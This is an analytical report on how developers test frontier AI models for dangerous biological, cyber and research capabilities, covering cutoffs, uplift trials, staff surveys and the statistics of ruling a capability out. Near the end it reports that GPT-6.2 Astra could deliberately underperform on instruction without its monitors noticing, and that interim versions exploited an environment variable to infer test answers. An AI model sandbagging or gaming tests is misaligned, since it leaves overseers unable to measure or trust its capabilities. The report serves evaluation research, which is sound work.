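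Some of the newest tests have no cutoff. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work by itself. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning results. This is more honest than inventing a number, and OpenAI may still learn something from the test, but outsiders can't tell from it what result would have changed the verdict.

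### Weighing many tests together

Developers can reply that no single score is meant to decide the matter. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all the available evidence, and experts may know things that a cutoff doesn't reflect, such as that a test is nearly saturated, that a model refused many of the questions, or that a high score came from memorized answers. When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it cited expert assessments as well as test results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw new ideas for biological threats from the model. According to the passage Turner quotes, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

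When a model scores close to the cutoff on one test, its results on other tests can help show whether it is below the threshold. If a model falls one bug short of the cutoff on a debugging test and far below the cutoffs on four unrelated tests, the five results together are much stronger evidence that it is below the threshold than the debugging score alone. The average of five tests of equal size and similar noise has less than half the standard error of a single test. The benefit is smaller if the tests share a weakness, such as poor tools for the model, because then all the scores will be too low.

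The way the tests are combined matters as much as the individual cutoffs. Suppose a model is at the cutoff on each of four unrelated tests and has an even chance of passing each one. If the developer acts when the model passes any test, it will act 94% of the time. If it requires at least three passes, it will act 31% of the time, and if it requires all four, only 6% of the time. A committee that chooses among these rules after seeing the scores can usually justify either acting or not acting on such a model, even if every cutoff was public from the start.

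Most reasonable ways of combining Astra's biology test results would have led to the same verdicts. One or two passes at the Critical level would have been much harder to interpret, and OpenAI's published cutoffs don't indicate what it would have decided.

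## What can small trials and surveys of people establish?

The thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern how much a model helps a person, which its score on a set of questions doesn't measure. The person has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and put the correct ones into practice, and might have managed without the model. Anthropic has therefore argued that tests of biological risk need real people, and that the fair comparison is with the internet, the most accessible alternative.

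An experiment that makes this comparison is called an uplift trial. Developers seldom run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices with some science education, and divide them into two groups, ideally at random. The control group gets only the internet. The other group also gets the model, usually a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Everyone has the same task and time limit. Graders, who ideally don't know which group each person was in, then score the work against a rubric written in advance. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two groups' scores.

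Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

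Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the lower cutoff to rule the capability out. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger safeguards the company adopted as a precaution.

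Uplift could not have reached the upper cutoff. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone who used Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4×.

### Why a ratio of two small averages is unstable

The control group's average is the denominator of the ratio, so a small change in it has a large effect. Suppose there were ten people in each group. If one control participant who scored 25% had scored zero instead, the control average would have fallen to 22.5% and the uplift would have risen to 2.8×, exactly at the cutoff. For the uplift to rise as much with the control scores unchanged, the people using Opus 4 would have needed to score about 70 more percentage points in total.

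Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for such a ratio. With A for the average score with the model and C for the control average, it keeps every ratio r for which

|A − rC| ≤ t√(SE_A² + r²SE_C²)

SE_A and SE_C are the standard errors of the two averages, and t is about 2.1 for two groups of ten. The interval depends heavily on what Anthropic means by "±", which it doesn't say.

| If "±13%" is | 95% interval for the uplift of Opus 4 |
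|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants | 1.8× to 3.9× |
| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.6× to 5.0× |
| The standard error of the average | 1.0× with no upper limit |

The last interval has no upper limit because the control group's true average could then be zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give a ratio of any size.

All three intervals include 2.8×, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53× as a pass. Unless the figures are standard errors, the trial clearly shows that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. Showing that the uplift was below 2.8× is much harder. Even if 13 points is the standard deviation, it would take about 120 people per group, with both averages unchanged, to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.8×.

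### What ten people per group can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a task is scored pass or fail, and 20% of people pass with the internet alone. Researchers put ten people in each group and use Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success rate with the model | Chance of a significant result |
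|---|---|
| 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 84% |

A model that doubled the success rate would therefore go undetected 94% of the time. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would require 80 to 90 people per group.

Graded scores are more informative because they distinguish a nearly correct plan from a hopeless one. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 13 points, ten people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points, which was the difference between the Sonnet 4 group and the control group in Anthropic's trial. But graded scores are harder to interpret, since a plan that earns 63% of the points may still have no chance of working.

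### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons concerns more skilled people, so the company has also run trials with biologists. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into two groups and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. It had decided in advance that the result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but graders didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

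Finding no successes among about ten people is weak evidence. If one in ten such biologists would succeed with the model's help, a group of ten would have no successes 35% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for zero out of ten goes up to 31%. The same limit applied when Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic scenario, and again found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to work.

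In another trial, PhD-level participants had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The rubric lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic gives most of the group sizes in its system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026.

| Model | People using the model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
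| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 appears less helpful than its predecessor. Anthropic suggests that the difference in the number of days may explain some of this, although it later added that all participants had 16 hours to work. Chance is another plausible explanation. If participants' failure counts had a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten would be 1.1, slightly larger than the observed gap.

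Anthropic also changed the cutoff. It had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal of rising capability, but for Opus 4.6 it lowered this to 1.8, so a model now has to help people write protocols with far fewer critical failures to set off the signal. Anthropic said the new number better reflects the obstacles people meet in carrying out a complex protocol. That may be true, and Opus 4.6 was on the same side of both cutoffs. But two months later, Mythos Preview scored 4.3, which would have set off the old signal. By then, Anthropic was using the trial to assess help with known weapons instead of novel ones, so the change may not have affected a verdict. It still shows why developers should explain a new cutoff in detail, especially when scores are approaching the old one.

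### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these trials ended with a written plan. A trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, improved on them mainly by using a much larger sample and real laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modeled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes, and they received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

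The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Only nine people completed the sequence. If two of them had been in the model group instead of the control group, the ratio would have been about 2.0.

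Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be much easier, with success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Roughly 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The control group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

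The result is more informative as a difference than as a ratio. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates puts the effect of the models between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. The trial therefore makes the expected gain of about 20 points very unlikely for the models and participants it studied. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the trial can't exclude a gain of 5 points, which would nearly double the number of novices who succeed.

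Other outcomes favored the models. About 69% of the people who had them completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). Seeing only one of these analyses could mislead a reader about how firm the finding is. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these results aren't independent, because the same people took part in every step.

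Hong and colleagues also analysed all the tasks together, using a statistical model that shares information between them. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right.) This suggests a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

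Novices gained much more in a 2026 trial that used written and computer-based biology problems. They were about four times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The two trials don't necessarily conflict, because someone can get a correct answer from a model and still contaminate a dish of cells. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

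### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 was at or near the limit of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools and surrounding software. A positive answer meant a probability above 50%. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered positively. It reports that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore gave the result as zero out of 16.

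Anthropic hadn't set a cutoff for this survey, but it said it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all kinds of work at the company.

The survey for Mythos Preview had 18 participants. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with them, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. It based its verdict mainly on the judgment of the executive responsible for its safety policy, who drew on conversations with employees and how they were using the model.

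### What a majority rule leaves out

For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had surveyed employees and applied a rule to their answers. According to a critic's summary, the rule required a majority of respondents to say that the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and a majority to say that it made them less than three times as productive. The critic agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but objected that the survey could satisfy the rule even if there was a large chance that the model was above the threshold. If a quarter of the employees thought the model could do the job, that alone would be considerable evidence that it could.

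A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose that each employee has a 60% chance of answering yes if the model can replace a researcher and a 10% chance if it can't, and that their errors are independent. Five yes answers out of 16 would then be about equally likely in both cases, so they wouldn't favor either conclusion. Seven would be about 190 times as likely if the model could do the job as if it couldn't. Under a majority rule, both results would count as evidence that it couldn't.

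The calculation depends on how often people say yes by mistake. If 30% of staff would misread the question and answer yes about any good model, five positive answers would mean little. Anthropic can be read as making this argument in its follow-up, where it reports that the positive answers for Opus 4.6 came largely from misunderstandings. Anthropic also broadened the sample. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, though, that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

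Anthropic also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said this would avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with its policy. A mistaken survey would therefore do less harm. Dropping the majority rule also lets Anthropic consider minority answers, but without any rule, outsiders can't tell how many positive answers would have changed the verdict.

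### Errors that more people would not fix

The 95% Wilson interval for five positive answers out of 16 is 14% to 56%, so the initial answers don't establish that most of Anthropic's technical staff would have said no. If the same share of 160 people answered positively, the interval would narrow to about 25% to 39%. But a larger sample wouldn't correct for a misleading question.

An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found several such problems. The lowest likelihood people could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported zero out of 16. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

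The survey also included a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could push employees toward answers that made the model look less capable. Employees may also have a stake in the result, because crossing the threshold could delay their company's product.

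The follow-up could introduce a bias even if nobody felt pressured, because Anthropic contacted only the five people who had said yes. Some of the 11 who said no might also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher, but corrections could only lower the count. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one unclear one.

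People may also be poor judges of how much a model helps them. METR's own experiments with software developers led it to doubt that employees give well-calibrated answers. In the Opus 4.6 survey, estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%. If all 16 people answered, removing the highest estimate would lower the average to about 115%. More respondents would make the average steadier, but it would still be wrong if most people overestimated their gains.

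METR rated the sample size as a minor issue, and the coarse answer options and doubtful self-assessments as significant ones. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

Uplift trials have comparable problems. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and 40% of those given access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the model well, so the trial could understate the danger. It could also overstate it, because participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and clear goals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists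 the need to obtain these among the obstacles that such studies remove. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and recruiting more undergraduates wouldn't settle it.

Results also become outdated. Righetti reports that developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, but a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper automated tests that developers run on every model. That would work best for models that a company can still restrict after release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, a trial that finds a large uplift comes too late for the company to restrict access.

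## When does failing a test show that a capability is absent?

None of the biologists in Anthropic's trials wrote a plan that was likely to work, and Astra stayed below every cutoff for Critical biological capability. Developers use results like these to conclude that a capability is absent, which is a stronger claim than saying they haven't observed it. The strength of the evidence for that claim depends on the number of failures and on whether the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

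### What a run of failures excludes

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

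| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The limit for ten attempts is lower than the 31% given earlier for ten biologists because the earlier interval split the 5% allowance for error between rates that were too low and rates that were too high. Here the whole 5% is used for rates that are too high.

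Even one success raises the number of attempts needed to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. An evaluator needs 59 attempts if none succeeds, 93 if one does and 124 if two do.

The success rate a developer must rule out depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Irregular has warned that a low success rate can look reassuring even though repeated attempts make the attack economically viable. If an attacker can make 20 attempts and the developer wants to show that the chance of any success is below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.26%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 1,169 test attempts without a success. At these levels, the developer needs about 58 failed test attempts for each attempt the attacker can make.

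### Seven Elite challenges

Irregular sorts its 226 challenges in real software and hardware into four difficulty bands. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest band, Elite. If those were seven independent trials, the upper limit on Astra's success rate would be about 35%.

If Irregular had drawn the seven targets at random from a large pool of similar ones, Astra's failure on all seven would be good evidence that it can't solve half of the pool, because a model that could solve half would fail all seven less than 1% of the time. But a model that could solve a tenth of the pool would fail all seven 48% of the time, so the result hardly counts against that possibility.

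Irregular did not draw the challenges at random. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes the test, staff predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably take. They don't plant flaws or know of a solution, so some Elite challenges may be impossible within the limits of the test, and failing those would reveal nothing about Astra. Irregular acknowledges that using planted or documented flaws would put an upper as well as a lower bound on a model's capability, and that it gave up the upper bound for realism.

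The predictions are also rough. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Since it did better on Hard than on Medium, the Elite band might not be harder than the Hard band either. Astra's seven failures are some evidence that Elite is harder, because a model that solved 39% of Elite challenges would miss all seven only 3% of the time. Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because it solved only 17% of the Hard challenges and would have missed all seven 27% of the time even if the two bands were equally difficult.

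Irregular therefore recommends judging capability from the whole suite rather than single challenges, and it records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A model that obtains this name by attacking through the browser has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches its goal. Partial progress on the Elite challenges would make Astra's failures less reassuring, but the published results for that band include only full solutions.

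The 35% figure is best read as a warning about how little seven failures can rule out, not as an estimate of how often Astra would break into hardened systems. It is consistent with the two successes that OpenAI's experts observed.

### Making absence the claim that needs proof

In their 2026 ICML paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a hypothesis to test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, and starts by assuming that the model's true rate is at least that high. The evaluator concludes that the rate is lower only if the number of successes would be improbably small at p₀. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high would be dangerous.

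This limits how often the evaluator clears a dangerous model, but the test also needs enough statistical power to clear a harmless one. Suppose p₀ is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. With 59 attempts and no successes allowed, the evaluator would clear the model only 55% of the time. With 124 attempts and up to two successes allowed, the evaluator would clear it 87% of the time. With seven attempts, no result could show that the rate is below 5%.

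Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and report that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to reliably detect a capability at the threshold the accompanying policy claim implied. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations. A developer could dispute which threshold its claim implied, since safety policies rarely state a success rate. But unless the developer says what rate it means to rule out, nobody can tell whether its test was large enough.

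Their paper also covers sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt and stops when it is strong enough. The method compares two rates, for example 5% and 1%, using a running ratio:

chance of the results so far if the rate is 1% / chance of the same results if the rate is 5%

After each attempt, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if the model's success rate is 1% divided by their probability if the rate is 5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by five. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below 5% and clears the model. If it falls to 1/10, the evaluator stops without clearing the model. These limits ensure that a model with a 5% rate is cleared at most 5% of the time and a model with a 1% rate is cleared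 at least 90% of the time.

A model that never succeeds would be cleared after 73 attempts, and one that succeeds 1% of the time would need about 110 on average. A fixed-size test with the same error limits would take 153. The saving depends on the success rates and error limits chosen. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put it at up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. That could matter a great deal when each attempt takes a day of computing and an expert's supervision.

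Stopping early without such a rule can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator runs 59 attempts, sees a success, runs another 59 and reports only the second batch. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one batch with no successes in two tries, and a 22% chance in five. Sequential methods avoid this problem, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, found that tests that allow stopping at any time detect fewer real effects at a given sample size than a test planned for that size. This is why a model with no successes needs 73 attempts here instead of 59.

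An evaluator can stop a test early without reducing its power if the outcome is already settled. For example, if the rule allows no successes in 59 attempts, the evaluator can stop at the first success because the model can no longer pass. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves this result in a study of the same problem for vaccines.

### Clearing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5% on each of ten capabilities and makes 59 independent attempts at each. It has a 39% chance of failing every attempt on at least one of them.

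The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% allowance by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the evaluator may clear one only if the result would have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring at the threshold rate. This takes 104 straight failures instead of 59. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that the method works however the tests are related.

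A stricter test also clears fewer harmless models. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* illustrates this trade-off with a simulation of 20 outcomes. When no effects were real, uncorrected tests produced at least one false finding 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to about 5%, but when three effects were real, it detected only 1.3 of them on average. In a test for absence, a missed effect would be a harmless capability that the developer fails to clear.

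Simes's method is less strict. For each capability, the evaluator calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing that few successes or fewer if the true rate were at the threshold. The evaluator then sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.5% for the smallest, 1% for the second smallest, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are at or above their thresholds. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) gives a short proof that this keeps the error rate at 5% when the tests are independent.

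Suppose a model failed all 59 attempts at each of ten capabilities. Each p-value would be 4.85%, so Bonferroni would clear none of the capabilities. Simes's method would reject the hypothesis that all ten success rates are at or above their thresholds, because the largest p-value is below 5%. That rejection shows only that at least one rate is below its threshold, which is of little use to a safety committee. Hochberg's procedure, an extension of Simes's method, would clear all ten individually. However, it relies on assumptions about how the tests are related, which deserve checking when the same tools or prompts could hold the model back in every test.

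### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

A developer may want to know how much a clean result should change its beliefs, as well as which rates the result rules out. Kaur (2026) studies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, for tests that use adversarial prompts to elicit harmful answers. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

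Kaur's main example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench. Suppose the model produces no harmful answers, and the question is whether its harm rate is 0.1% or half that. The likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%, down from 50%. The result is weak evidence partly because the two rates are close. If the alternative were a model that never causes harm, the ratio would be 0.59 and the chance would fall to 37%. That change is still small because even a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give 520 clean answers 59% of the time.

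The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07, and the chance that the model has the higher rate would fall from 50% to 7%. One harmful answer would then favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

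Kaur also ties the amount of evidence needed to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, the developer would need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from half that rate would then take 915 clean answers. The same test would take 9,204 clean answers for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

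Counting prompts can also overstate the number of trials. If an expert sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. By that standard, the two pandemic experts who tried to get new ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra ran two trials at most. If both count as failures, the upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 78%.

### What more trials cannot repair

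All of these calculations assume that a capable model would have some chance of succeeding on every attempt. But a flaw in the test could hide the capability every time. Let s be the chance of such a flaw, and suppose a capable model otherwise succeeds at rate p while an incapable one never does. After n failures, the likelihood ratio is

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first part stays the same. The table shows the effect for someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability and believes a capable model would succeed on 5% of attempts.

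| Chance that the test hides the capability | Chance the model is capable after 20 failures | After 59 failures | After 299 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 30% | 36% | 25% | 23% |

If there is a 30% chance that the test cannot reveal the capability, going from 59 attempts to 299 adds almost no evidence that the capability is absent. The developer would learn more by improving the test.

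Poor elicitation can hide a capability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says developers do too little to draw out their models' abilities and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capability because a better method might always reveal more. A test can't prove that a capability is absent under every possible method, but a developer can still have good evidence that it is absent under the methods attackers are likely to use in the next few months.

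Astra's score of 0.0% on one of OpenAI's retired biology tests may reflect how it answered as well as what it knew about proteins. Each problem showed the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but didn't say how many were correct. A version of Astra trained not to refuse also scored 0.0%, while the older Sol scored 7.6%. If the test had one problem for each of its 492 binding sites, the upper limit on Astra's rate would be 0.6%, but a model that always picked one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI retired the test partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one candidate was correct. They inferred this from an environment variable (a setting that running programs can read) whose name included "single_true".

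The test tasks may also not resemble the threat. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another set unless the evaluator has some reason to link them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can guarantee performance across a whole family of tasks, and find that the amount of testing needed depends on how the test environments differ. Such a guarantee still covers only the family that the evaluator has defined. In the theoretical model of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), evaluators lack good tests for the more dangerous abilities. As the simulated AI system gains more of those abilities, their estimate of its danger falls further behind the actual level.

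Finally, failing a test shows that a capability is absent only if the model tried to pass. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to, but it weakens the argument that OpenAI would have noticed if it did. If a model recognizes a test and deliberately fails, it may fail every task for the same reason, in which case more failures would add no evidence that the capability is absent.

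### Failing at something much easier

Defenders of small tests can reply that it doesn't take 299 attempts to conclude that a person who can't add fractions won't solve differential equations. Failing a much easier task can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that had it would almost never fail that task.

If a model with the dangerous capability would pass an easy task 90% of the time, it would fail three independent tasks of that kind in a row only 0.1% of the time. With realistic tasks that such a model passes 10% of the time, it would take 66 failures to provide equally strong evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur gives a similar example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides roughly as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

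The evaluator needs evidence for the 90% figure. Kaur recommends running the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has results that can serve this purpose. Zero Energy is its hardest simulated network for testing cyberattacks, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs.

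The zero-success formula also works in reverse, so 12 successes out of 12 put the lower limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 78%. A model with at least that rate would fail three runs in a row at most about 1% of the time. Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it couldn't do what the Astra models did under those conditions. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, the same failures could have meant that the network was impossible to break into.

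A developer testing the most capable model yet may have no stronger model to use as a control. The developer can instead check that human experts can solve the tasks, or plant a flaw that it knows how to exploit. Either would show that the tasks are possible, but not how often a dangerous model would succeed.

The easier task must also be one that the dangerous work requires. OpenAI uses an easier task when it tests whether a model can predict how mutations affect a protein. The model gets measurements for about half of the mutations, which makes the problem more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI infers that a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". That inference is reasonable if a designer has to make such predictions, but less convincing if they could test many variants in a laboratory or use specialized software instead. Astra's score of 0.40 is also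 far from a complete failure, and nobody knows what a model with Critical capability would score.

A model's weaknesses don't always limit it in the way a person's would. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, where Sol did about as well. Yet Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. An evaluator who used evasion to measure overall skill would have missed that improvement.

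Failure on easier tasks is therefore the strongest evidence that a capability is absent when the model fails tests of several different prerequisites, a comparable model or person passes them under the same conditions, and the transcripts show real attempts instead of refusals or broken tools. A few dozen tasks may then be enough. But as models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers have to rely on harder ones. Failing these is weaker evidence of absence because a model that has the capability is more likely to fail them too.

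The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows leading models scoring near zero on its hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. A challenge can become easier even if the model doesn't change, so a model that fails it in June might solve it in September. Irregular notes that new tools and techniques can turn an attack that once took Elite skill into a routine one, and it warns against comparing runs from different dates, even on the same set of challenges.

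## When have developers raised safeguards because they could not rule a capability out?

When tests can't rule out a capability, a developer can wait for better evidence or add safeguards anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly added safeguards. This decision is a precautionary designation, in which the developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the evidence can't show that it hasn't.

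### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, to any model that had reached a capability threshold and to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. The threshold at issue was the ability to substantially help someone obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

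Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53× in the uplift trial, close to Anthropic's lower cutoff of 2.8×. Anthropic released the model under the ASL-3 Standard but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections.

Anthropic added classifiers to limit misuse. These are separate models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. The company also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice.

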